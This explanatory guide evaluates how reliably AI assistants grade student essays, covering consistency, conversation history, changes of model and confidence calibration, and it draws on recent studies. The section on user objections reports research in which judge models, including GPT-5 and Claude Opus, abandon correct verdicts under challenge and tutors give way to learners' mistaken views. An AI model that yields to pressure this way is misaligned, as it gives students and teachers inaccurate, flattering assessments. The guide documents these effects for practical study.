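Averaging scores cancels errors that go up in one session and down in another, but not errors that go the same way every time. Suppose a severe grader gives 8, 9 and 10 in three sessions to an essay that the teacher marks at 14. The average of 9 is steadier than any single score but still five points too low.

In the measurement theory that the audit's coefficient comes from, dependability usually counts differences in severity between judges as error. Sunkavalli's φ leaves them out because it covers only one model's repeated runs, so a model that marks every essay 189 points too low can still have a φ near 1. To estimate how well one score would hold up if any of the 12 models might do the marking, we have to add the variances for severity and for the models' disagreements over particular topics and essays, which total 7,764. Dependability then falls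 to 0.59 for a single run, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.64.

Running the grader repeatedly also does little to bring its scores closer to people's. With three runs per essay, the models' typical error against the human scores was 191 points on average. It would be about 194 points with a single run and about 189 if all the variation between runs were removed. Adjusting the scores with 30 essays that people had already marked reduced the typical error to 162 points. A teacher with spare time would therefore gain more from marking a few more essays by hand than from running the grader many times.

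Tiwari's study shows that consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Nine people rated the same 300 answers and agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. Each model's score was an average of three runs, yet the correlation with the human average was only 0.28 for Llama 3 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5. Llama 3 scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen2.5 scored them 9.5 points too high. Llama 3 was more repeatable than Qwen2.5 but less accurate. Both models are small and old, and a weaker one, GPT-2, wrote all the answers, so the size of these errors is weak evidence of how accurate current graders are.

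Majority votes have the same limit. Suppose an essay deserves to pass. If the grader passes it in 70 per cent of sessions, a majority of three sessions will pass it 78 per cent of the time. If the grader passes it in only 30 per cent, the majority will pass it 22 per cent of the time, so the vote makes the wrong verdict more likely.

A majority vote across repeated runs still helps when the judge is right more often than wrong on most pieces of work. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on factual consistency, a majority of three runs raised accuracy from 79.4 to 80.6 per cent for Qwen 3 and from 69.8 to 72.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. They also report that switching off random sampling made the models less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak because the losses were at most 0.7 percentage points and no larger than about one standard deviation between ordinary runs.

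Extra sessions are most useful near a pass mark. An essay that scores 17 in the history course will rarely fall below 12 in a second session, but one that scores 12 or 13 may well. The teacher could first use marked essays to correct the grader's severity, then run the essays that score between 10 and 14 twice more and average the three totals. Without that correction, the teacher would re-mark essays around the wrong boundary.

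## Does the assistant's standard shift during a conversation?

An essay can get a different mark in the middle of a conversation than in a new one, because the model also reads everything earlier in the chat. The mark can change in response to verdicts already in the chat, other work in the same message, an earlier score for the same essay, or objections from the user. The instructions may also lose some of their force as the chat gets longer. Almost all the evidence comes from researchers who called models directly, and only some of them used students' work.

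### Earlier verdicts in the same chat

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from City University of Hong Kong, found that grading many reports in one conversation changed both their grades and their ranking. Graduate students in a software engineering course had each written a report on a research paper. Grok-4.1-Fast graded 50 of the reports in three ways: each one separately, all in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

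The grades from both conversations differed significantly from the separate grades (p < 0.001), but not from each other. The order of the reports changed as well:

| Comparison | ICC |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical conversation and separate grading | 0.374 |
| Reverse conversation and separate grading | 0.511 |
| Alphabetical and reverse conversations | 0.532 |

These are consistency ICCs, which ignore uniform changes in severity. When Grok graded all 180 reports from the course separately, three times, the ICC between two runs was never below 0.67. The low figures in the table compare averages of three runs, which should vary less than single runs, so random variation between sessions probably doesn't explain them.

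It is less clear that the conversations made the grades worse. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size or direction of the shift. They report that separate grading was best at finding weak work. Its bottom fifth included 42 per cent of the reports that human markers had graded B or lower, compared with 33 and 25 per cent for the two conversations. But judging by those percentages, there were only 12 such reports, of which separate grading found five and the conversations found four and three.

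The history in this study held both the earlier reports and the model's verdicts on them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used artificial histories to control the verdicts. Twelve models answered yes/no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether a meal was a healthy choice. They judged each of 63 test items alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. These earlier answers were 90 per cent "no" in some histories, 90 per cent "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest. Each model judged every item ten times under each condition.

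A model's most common answer with a conversation history differed from the one it gave without a history in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. The rate was 29 per cent for code and 6 per cent for meals. Chance explains little of this, since repeated answers without a history agreed about 97 per cent of the time. Answers tended to shift further on items where the model was less consistent to begin with.

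Temkit's published figures seem to show that a history of earlier answers pushes models towards "yes", although Temkit concludes that it pushes them towards "no", especially when the history is full of "no" answers. The study's score is positive when a model moves towards the majority answer in the history. It averaged +0.053 after mostly "yes" and −0.113 after mostly "no", so by this definition "yes" became more common in both cases. A separate test on code supports that reading, because two models gave "yes" average probabilities of 0.13 and 0.14 without a history, and every history tested raised them. The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but it doesn't establish that a grader that has just failed ten essays will be harsher on the eleventh.

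Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as fifty, so starting a new chat after every ten essays would probably help little. The chat's content mattered more than its length. On code, fifty earlier judgements shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's answers by 30 percentage points, while fifty factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, shifted them by 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shifts were 45 and 18 points.

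Temkit also tested whether models bias themselves when they judge items one after another. Three small models judged 21 items in a single chat, with their own earlier answers as the history. The first seven items were clearly good, the next seven borderline and the last seven clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 at about the point where the bad items began, and its correlation with position was 0.86. Temkit calls this dramatic drift, but a perfect judge would also say "yes" to the good items and "no" to the bad ones. The observed correlation lies between the 0.82 that such a judge would produce by giving all the borderline items the same answer and the 0.94 it would produce by splitting its answers evenly on each of them.

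A better test is to compare the answers with those the models gave to the same items in fresh chats. When the items were sorted, the two sets of answers did not differ significantly. When good and bad items alternated, the trend with position disappeared, as it would for a perfect judge, but the two sets then differed significantly. Temkit recommends alternating when items must share a chat, but a teacher has little reason, based on this test, to expect that to help.

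### Several essays in one message

A teacher might paste in five essays at once and ask for five marks. By the time the model marks the fourth, it has read all five essays and written three marks. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much an item's verdict depends on the others in its batch. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items on each of three tasks: whether social-media comments were harmful, whether short student answers were correct, and how many stars a review had given. Xie and Alanwar put the items into random batches of 25, reshuffled them into new batches, and compared the verdicts.

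| Task and models | Decisions that changed in a new batch |
|---|---|
| Harm and student answers, five smaller models | 11% to 22% |
| Harm and student answers, four larger models | 6% to 15% |
| Star ratings, five smaller models | 3% to 4% |

For the smaller models, relabelling the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4 per cent of decisions on harm and student answers. The other items in the batch changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than that. One student, asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, wrote that the optimum is within the range, which matches the reference answer. One model marked this answer correct when judging it alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches.

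A teacher who checked only overall accuracy would miss most of this. On harm and student answers, the smaller models' ability to rank positive items above negative ones changed by no more than 3.3 percentage points when they judged in batches. Some items moved up and others down, so the changes largely cancelled out. Xie and Alanwar also show why small changes in score can produce many changes in verdict. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, half the items pass, and the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in scores. Then two random batches will give different verdicts on this share of items:

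changed verdicts = arccos(1 − D) / π

If D is 1 per cent, 4.5 per cent of verdicts change, and if D is 10 per cent, 14.4 per cent change. Even a slight push can change the verdict on an essay near the pass mark, and many essays are near it when the mark is set at the median.

Most of the effect came from the order of the other items and the item's own place in the batch. The selection of items explained less, 11 to 22 per cent of the variation between batches. The researchers also interrupted the models just before a verdict and swapped in material from another batch. Replacing the verdicts already written changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions, and replacing the other texts changed 9 to 26 per cent. Both the earlier verdicts and the other texts therefore affect decisions, at least in small models.

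Smaller batches and majority votes help only somewhat. With five items per message, 9 to 16 per cent of decisions differed from the models' decisions on single items, compared with 12 to 23 per cent with fifty. Judging each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority still left 52 to 60 per cent of the changes between batches in place. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, which may be less sensitive, and the effect may differ between essays and one-sentence answers.

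### An earlier score for the same work

When a student resubmits an essay, the old mark may still be in the chat or on the title page. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score pulls the new one towards it. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one version of the prompt, a note described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4 and so revealed nothing about the text.

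The note lowered the scores that seven of the eight models gave. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 on average, which would be 2.8 points on the history course's 20-point scale. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03, while Llama 3.1 8B's showed no clear change. The share of texts that reached the threshold dropped by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

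The attempt number may account for part of this, because the researchers never showed the earlier score without it. They also used only failing scores, so we don't know whether a passing score, such as 17 out of 20, would raise the next one. When they tested GPT-4.1 more closely on one piece of creative writing, the exact value of the earlier score hardly mattered, and a 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as a 3.9 did.

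Kapetanovic and colleagues found similar effects when a model assigns categories, using messages that a company had checked for compliance with its rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these when it judged them without seeing the old label, but only 11.3 per cent when it could see it. On another 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label cut its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. An office that uses a second pass to catch mistakes should therefore hide the first verdict from the assistant.

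Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict is less dependable. In the compliance test, such a warning removed the average loss of accuracy. The same warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, where the earlier score lowered the mark by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

Earlier judgements of the same work can also make a grader more lenient. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams held as chats, in which a grader updated its assessment after each of the student's turns. This grader gave 20 of 40 students the top grade. When Claude Fable 5 graded the complete transcripts afresh, it gave the top grade to two. The researchers then repeated the fresh grading with the original model, GPT-5.2, and concluded that the difference came from the procedure rather than the change of model. The running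 assessment apparently gave too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions. A teacher who discusses several drafts with the grader should have it mark the final version separately.

### When the user objects

A grader should change a mark if a teacher points out a source it overlooked, but not merely because the teacher says the mark seems harsh. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to objections. The models judged, for example, whether a request was unsafe or whether an AI had written a text. They gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original.

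| Challenge | Yes/no, after one turn | Yes/no, after ten | 1 to 5, after one turn | 1 to 5, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A claim that an expert disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| A false claim that several reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

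The scores from 1 to 5 look more stable partly because the researchers counted only moves of two places or more. In the history course, a move of one place on a single criterion can turn a fail into a pass. But the researchers deliberately chose borderline items, and on an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the rates were 5 to 13 percentage points lower for everything except the adaptive model.

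Models differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts when challenged. Averaged over all the tasks and challenges, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81 per cent of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42 per cent. Repeating a request doesn't show how easily a model's verdicts change under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2 per cent of its verdicts after trivial variations such as asking again, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44 per cent under sustained pressure.

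Most of the changes were for the worse. Where the correct answer was known, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70 per cent of those under pressure from the adaptive model. Most changes can do harm even when a model gives up its wrong verdicts more readily than its right ones, because the more accurate a grader is, the more right verdicts it has to lose when all of them are challenged. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two replies, then argued for the other one. The models abandoned 54 per cent of their wrong choices and 45 per cent of their right ones, but 68 per cent of the original choices were right, so 64 per cent of the changes did harm.

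In that study, none of the 200 verdicts changed when Dutta and Moharir asked the models to reconsider without favouring either reply. When the researchers argued for the reply that the model had rejected, 49 per cent changed, and 74 per cent did when the challenge cited outside experts. In a further test, the researchers chose which reply to argue for without regard to the model's verdict. Only 19 per cent of verdicts changed, and the models ended up with the reply the researchers had argued for no more often than after a neutral question. Some of the changes may therefore reflect general wavering under challenge rather than agreement with the user.

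The same argument is also more persuasive when it comes from the user. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and a rival answer to each. The models accepted the rival answer more often when a user offered it as a reply than when they compared both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made the rival answer more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and a casual remark could sway the models more than a formal critique.

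These studies didn't test essay marks, but the situation arises in teaching. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes a course in which students could use an online form to object to a model's marks, and the researchers passed the objections to a model. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 acted as tutors and gave way to a learner's mistaken view in about 14 per cent of cases. A safer way to handle an appeal is to re-mark the essay in a new session and direct the grader to the disputed passage, without mentioning the old mark or the mark the student wants. If the new mark differs, the teacher should decide between them.

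### Instructions in a long chat

The instructions of a custom GPT stay in the context for every reply, but the model may follow them less closely as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on this problem, including a 2024 study in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suspected cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its context against one another. In a longer conversation, the instructions may get a smaller share of attention, and the model may return to its default behavior. A grader would then mark more by its general idea of a good essay and less by the rubric.

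The problem persists in much longer chats. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and found that they became substantially worse at following users' instructions as turns and instructions accumulated. Stronger models may keep following instructions for longer. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed its word limit in the second turn, as conflicting requests about style built up, while GPT-4.1 kept to its limits throughout. Restating the original rules in the fourth turn made Llama comply again. Training can also help. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, found that training on long conversations reduced the decline.

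These tests covered things like style, length and assigned characters, and adherence to a rubric could weaken at a different rate. The teacher may first notice the lapse in the format, for example if the grader starts to award half marks or leaves out its reasons. A skill may be more vulnerable than a GPT, since the model might read the rubric only once, when it loads the skill, and then mark thirty essays. Pasting the criteria and score levels into each message is a reasonable precaution, although the earlier verdicts would still be in the chat.

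### A fresh session for each essay

Starting a new session for each essay removes the earlier verdicts, the other essays and any arguments about them. It also keeps the conversation short, so there is less text to dilute the instructions. Zhou and colleagues recommend this practice in their conclusion, but elsewhere they advise a new session only for each batch. A new session for each essay has better support, because five earlier judgements or a batch of five were enough to change verdicts in the other studies.

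Starting a new session doesn't correct the assistant's severity or reduce random variation between sessions. It also doesn't remove information that the teacher supplies again. If the file still has "second attempt, first mark 9/20" on its first page, the model will read that in the new session too, just as it will read a message that begins "I thought this one was rather good".

The main drawback of grading each answer in a separate session is that the assistant can't compare answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out that a model that grades every answer independently has no memory of its earlier decisions, so it can't check them for consistency, whereas human markers rarely grade answers in isolation. Suppose two history students cite a novel as evidence of what people believed at the time, and the rubric doesn't specify whether fiction counts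 as a specific source. In separate sessions, the grader might accept the novel in one essay and reject it in the other. The teacher then has to spot the problem, add a rule to the instructions and re-mark both essays.

Comparison can also help a model tell similar items apart. When the four larger models in Xie and Alanwar's study judged comments one at a time, they gave many of them the same harm level. When they judged comments in batches, their ratings were more spread out, and they were better at ranking harmful comments above harmless ones, by 1 to 6 percentage points. On student answers, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 3.5. Batch verdicts can also be more accurate than separate ones. The researchers had the five smaller models judge each item in fifteen different batches, then looked at the items where the majority of batch verdicts disagreed with the separate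 verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label for more than half of these items.

The main reason to grade each essay in a separate session is fairness, since a student's mark shouldn't depend on which essay the teacher pasted in before theirs. The teacher can still get some of the benefit of comparison by putting marked extracts in the instructions, because the grader then compares every essay with the same examples.

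For a class of 30, the remedy requires 30 new chats. Developers who call a model from a program pay little extra, since some companies charge a tenth or less of the normal price for instructions that repeat at the start of each request.

A teacher who finds separate sessions too laborious can adapt the earlier check on attached files to test whether a single chat is good enough. The grader marks ten essays twice with a separate session for each essay, and once with all ten in a single chat. If the marks from the single chat differ from the separate marks by clearly more than the two sets of separate marks differ from each other, the essays need separate sessions. The order of the essays also matters, so the teacher should repeat the single chat with the essays in reverse order before relying on a good result.

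## What happens to the scores when the underlying model is replaced?

Replacing the underlying model can change the scores even when the rubric stays the same. In Sunkavalli's audit, switching to a newer model raised or lowered the average score for the same essays by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. People who use packaged assistants often can't refuse such a replacement and may not notice it.

### Who decides when the model changes

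In ChatGPT, the company decides. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches the GPTs that used it to "a similar current model". This happened three times in early 2026:

| Date | Models that OpenAI retired from ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 13 February | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, and GPT-5 Instant and Thinking |
| 11 March | GPT-5.1 Instant, Thinking and Pro |
| 3 April | GPT-4o in custom GPTs on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, which had kept it longer |

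OpenAI (2026) announced most of the February retirements on 29 January, giving users fifteen days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the affected GPTs moved to the closest equivalent among GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro. "Equivalent" presumably refers to a model's place in the product range, not how strictly it marks.

Colleagues using the same assistant on the same day can also get verdicts from different models, because OpenAI may automatically select a similar model if a user's account doesn't include the one the builder recommended.

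Developers who call a model from their own software have more control, because they can request a dated version, such as GPT-4o from 20 November 2024. The date matters because OpenAI can update a model without renaming it, as it did with GPT-4o during the Chilean study.

Dated versions also expire, but later than the same models in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT about four months after the date on its developer version, which it will keep running until 1 April 2027. It will shut down the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions.

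A developer is also more likely to notice the change, because requests to the old version fail after the shutdown date instead of going to a substitute. When Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the audit, the service similarly rejected all twelve essays that Sunkavalli was using as a regular check. Until the shutdown, developers can run both versions, and OpenAI advises comparing them on representative requests before switching. A GPT user can't make that comparison once the old model is gone.

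### How far the scores moved

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the same 977 Portuguese essays with the same rubric. A plus sign means the newer model was more lenient. The last column is calculated from the published averages for the four sets of English essays.

| Change of model | Portuguese essays, out of 1,000 | Same shift, out of 20 | English essays, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.9 | Not tested |
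| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −2.7 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The Portuguese shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. If two models marked to the same standard, an essay's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. Sunkavalli therefore repeatedly flipped the signs of the essays' score changes at random to estimate how large an average shift chance alone could produce. In 99 per cent of these random versions, the largest shift across the five pairs was smaller than all five real shifts. This comparison was part of the audit's original plan.

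How one update changes the scores doesn't predict how the next will. The Sonnet models became more lenient and then much harsher. The direction of the change can also depend on the essays, since Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than Sonnet 4.5 on Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on English ones. A builder therefore needs to test a new model on work from the assignment it will mark.

Someone who checked only correlation with the human scores would have had no warning, because in all five pairs the newer model's correlation was the same as the older model's or slightly higher. Quadratic weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay about the same too. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, it fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

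The models ran on a hosted service, so some of each shift may come from the serving software rather than the models. A builder who uses such a service gets both changes together anyway. More importantly, the audit included no models from OpenAI or Google, so it didn't measure how far scores moved when GPTs switched models in 2026.

### A decline that never happened

Suppose a school uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark practice essays one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next. The two cohorts write equally well, and human markers would give both an average of 600. Going by the audit, the first cohort would average 544 and the second 411. The fall of 133 points is about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, and the school might look for problems in its teaching. With the two Nova models, the school would see a rise of 125 points, which it would probably be less likely to question.

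Sunkavalli tested adjusting each version in the Sonnet pair separately, using 100 anchor essays. This reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1 on average. In any one attempt, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points either way, or about 0.3 on the history course's scale.

Keeping the old adjustment can be worse than making none. Nova Lite marked 148 points below the human average, so a school that used it might reasonably add 148 to every score. Nova 2 Lite marked only 23 points below. If the school kept adding 148 after the switch, its scores would be 125 points too high on average, compared with 23 points too low if it made no adjustment.

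A harsher model isn't necessarily worse. Sonnet 4.6 had the least error of all 12 models once its average difference was removed, so with a new adjustment, the school would lose no accuracy by upgrading and might gain a little.

### Testing for a shift

The teacher can check for a change of standard by having both models mark the same anchor essays:

1. While the old model is still available, have it mark the essays, each in a new session, and save the scores.
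2. When the model changes, have the new one mark the same essays with the same rubric.
3. Subtract the old score from the new one for each essay.
4. Test whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

Suppose the history teacher does this with 20 essays and gets these invented results:

| Change in total | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

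The average change is −0.95 points and the standard deviation of the changes is 1.23. The usual test for such data is the paired t-test:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of essays)

Here t is −0.95 / (1.23 / √20), or −3.4. With 20 essays, a t beyond 2.09 in either direction would occur 5 per cent of the time if the standard hadn't changed, so the new model is probably harsher. The drop in scores is plausibly between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

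It is important that both models mark the same essays. The quality of the Portuguese essays varied with a standard deviation of about 117 points, so the difference between the averages of two different sets of 20 would have a standard deviation of at least 37 points by chance. When both models mark the same 20 essays, differences in essay quality cancel out, and this standard deviation falls to between 11 and 23 points, depending on the pair of models.

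The test compares only the two models, so the teacher can run it without human marks, but will need them to find out which model is closer to the right standard and to work out a new adjustment.

A test may find no significant shift only because it was too small. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift of a given size. In tests that Sunkavalli added after the main study, 20 essays detected four of the five shifts with a power of at least 0.86. The fifth, a 19-point shift between the two Opus models, took about 100 essays to detect with a power of 0.99. The spread of differences in the audit suggests that with 20 essays the power for this shift was at most 0.4.

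A common rule of thumb gives the number of essays needed for a power of about 0.8:

essays needed = 8 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift that matters)²

With the history teacher's standard deviation of 1.23, detecting a shift of one point takes about 12 essays, or a few more because the rule slightly underestimates the number needed for small sets. Detecting half a point takes about 49. These figures assume that the teacher marks future sets in the same way. Sunkavalli averaged three runs per essay for each model, so each model produced 60 markings for 20 essays. With only one run per essay, the differences would be noisier and a shift would be harder to detect.

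The test also gives false alarms. When Sunkavalli applied it to two sets of scores from the same version, it signalled a change 4 to 6 per cent of the time. A teacher who tests every month should expect a false alarm about every twenty months, so a positive result is worth repeating before changing anything.

Tracking weighted kappa against human marks is a weaker alternative. Its power to detect the 133-point Sonnet shift was 0.77 with 20 essays and 0.93 with 50. It also doesn't show the direction or size of a shift, which the teacher needs to correct the scores.

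But a stable average can hide changes to individual marks. If the new model raises half the marks by two points and lowers the other half by two, the average stays the same. In the audit, the changes for individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, whereas random variation between runs would typically produce about 35. At the top of that range, roughly a third of essays would still move by more than two points out of 20 after correcting for the average shift. The teacher should therefore also count how many anchor essays change between pass and fail.

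If the model changes while a teacher is marking a class's essays, the fairest solution is to re-mark the earlier ones with the new model. Otherwise, students' marks depend partly on when the teacher marked their essays.

### From a custom GPT or Gem to a skill

No published study appears to have scored the same work with a custom GPT or Gem and then with the skill that replaced it. The companies describe how the products differ but give no figures for the effect on verdicts, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how skills work.

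The move may change the underlying model. Some sessions may also lack the rubric, because a skill's full instructions load only when the model or the user calls for them (OpenAI, *Skills*).

If a skill loads only some of the time, the model would mark one class by two standards. Suppose the skill fails to load for six essays in a class of 30, and the model marks those six two points higher than it would have with the rubric. (Plain chat was also the more lenient judge in the Singapore design study.) The class average rises by only 0.4 points, which is easy to miss, but six students get two points that the others don't. A teacher comparing the old and new graders can catch this by looking for a few large changes in individual scores as well as a shift in the average.

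Siddiqui notes that someone who shares a Gemini skill must separately grant access to any attached Google Drive files. A colleague who has the skill but can't open the rubric file may get marks that don't reflect the rubric at all. The owner can also let colleagues edit the skill, and they may change the standard.

Because the model and the product can change together, a single comparison before and after the move won't reveal the cause of a difference. Four runs on the same anchor essays would separate the main possibilities:

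| Run | Setup | What the comparison with the previous run measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Custom GPT with its current model | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Custom GPT with the model that the skill will use | The change of model |
| 3 | Skill, named in every message | The change of product |
| 4 | Skill, not named | Leaving the model to decide whether to load it |

The teacher can do the second run only if the account offers a choice of models. On most plans, custom GPTs stop running on 11 December 2026, so the teacher has to finish the first two runs by then. It is safer to do them before migrating, because OpenAI makes the original GPT read-only afterwards.

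A teacher who misses that date may still be able to use last term's scores as a baseline. If the old grader marked each essay in its own session and the teacher kept both the essays and the scores, the new skill can mark 20 of the essays again.

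## Does the assistant know when its judgement is doubtful?

An assistant can give some warning that a verdict is doubtful, but its stated confidence is usually higher than its accuracy justifies. A more reliable method is to have the assistant score the same work many times and have a person mark the cases where the scores disagree. In the most thorough test, this brought most grades into line with human ones and saved a little under half of the marking time. Neither method catches an error that the model makes every time. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers called directly, rather than through custom assistants.

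### Three signals of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence from three signals, and someone with a packaged assistant can normally use two of them:

| Signal | How to get it | In a packaged assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage or from 1 to 10 | Yes, through the instructions |
| Token probability | Read the probability that the model gave to the word or number of its verdict | Not normally, because the chat shows only the finished text |
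| Agreement | Collect several verdicts on the same work and find the share that match the most common one | Yes, with a new session for each verdict |

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on repeated grading because this method works with any model, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities users can't see.

The signals can conflict. Once the history grader has written that an essay "relies on few sources", 2 is almost the only evidence score that fits, so the token probability of the 2 may be 99 per cent even if the grader would open differently in another session and give a 3. Only repeating the grading would reveal that doubt. The model's stated confidence need not match either of the other signals, because the model writes "90 per cent sure" in the same way as any other text. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*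 (2026), a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy when its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse.

The teacher also has to decide what the confidence refers to. Asking "How sure are you of this mark?" works poorly for a total out of 20, because it's unclear whether 13 instead of 14 counts as wrong. It's better to ask "How sure are you that this essay should pass?", because the teacher can check the answer.

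### Measuring confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90 per cent confidence and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group and weight it by the group's share of all verdicts:

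ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts × size of the gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Suppose the history grader answers 200 yes/no questions about essays and the teacher checks them all:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 | 1.0 |

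The expected calibration error (ECE) is 12.5 points. The bottom group adds to it even though the grader was underconfident there, because ECE is calculated from the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not help the teacher decide which verdicts to check. This grader was right 70.5 per cent of the time overall, so if it had attached "70.5 per cent" to every verdict, its ECE would have been zero, but the teacher couldn't have told which verdicts were more doubtful. The AUC is a better measure for this purpose. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a useless one. In the table it is 0.51, so using the confidence scores to pick essays to check would be little better than picking them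 at random.

### How overconfident are model judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the confidence of 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The judges had no rubric. These are the results for six of the models when they stated their own confidence:

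| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 |

The other signals did not fix the overconfidence. For GPT-4o, the ECE was 47.1 points when confidence was measured by agreement among ten verdicts and 45.1 when it was measured by token probability. The most accurate models were also the best calibrated, partly because a judge that is nearly always sure looks better calibrated the more often it is right. Four of the 14 models had accuracies between 20 and 42 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, so the scoring presumably also counted ties or unusable replies as errors, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

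*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that is much closer to what a rubric-driven grader does. Seven open models decided whether students' answers met individual rubric items. The answers came from three collections: long chemistry explanations, short answers on general science, and short answers on electric circuits. The AUC figures below are averages over the three collections, calculated from the published results.

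| Signal | Average ECE, in points | AUC, three smaller models | AUC, four larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 16.6 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five verdicts | 22.9 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

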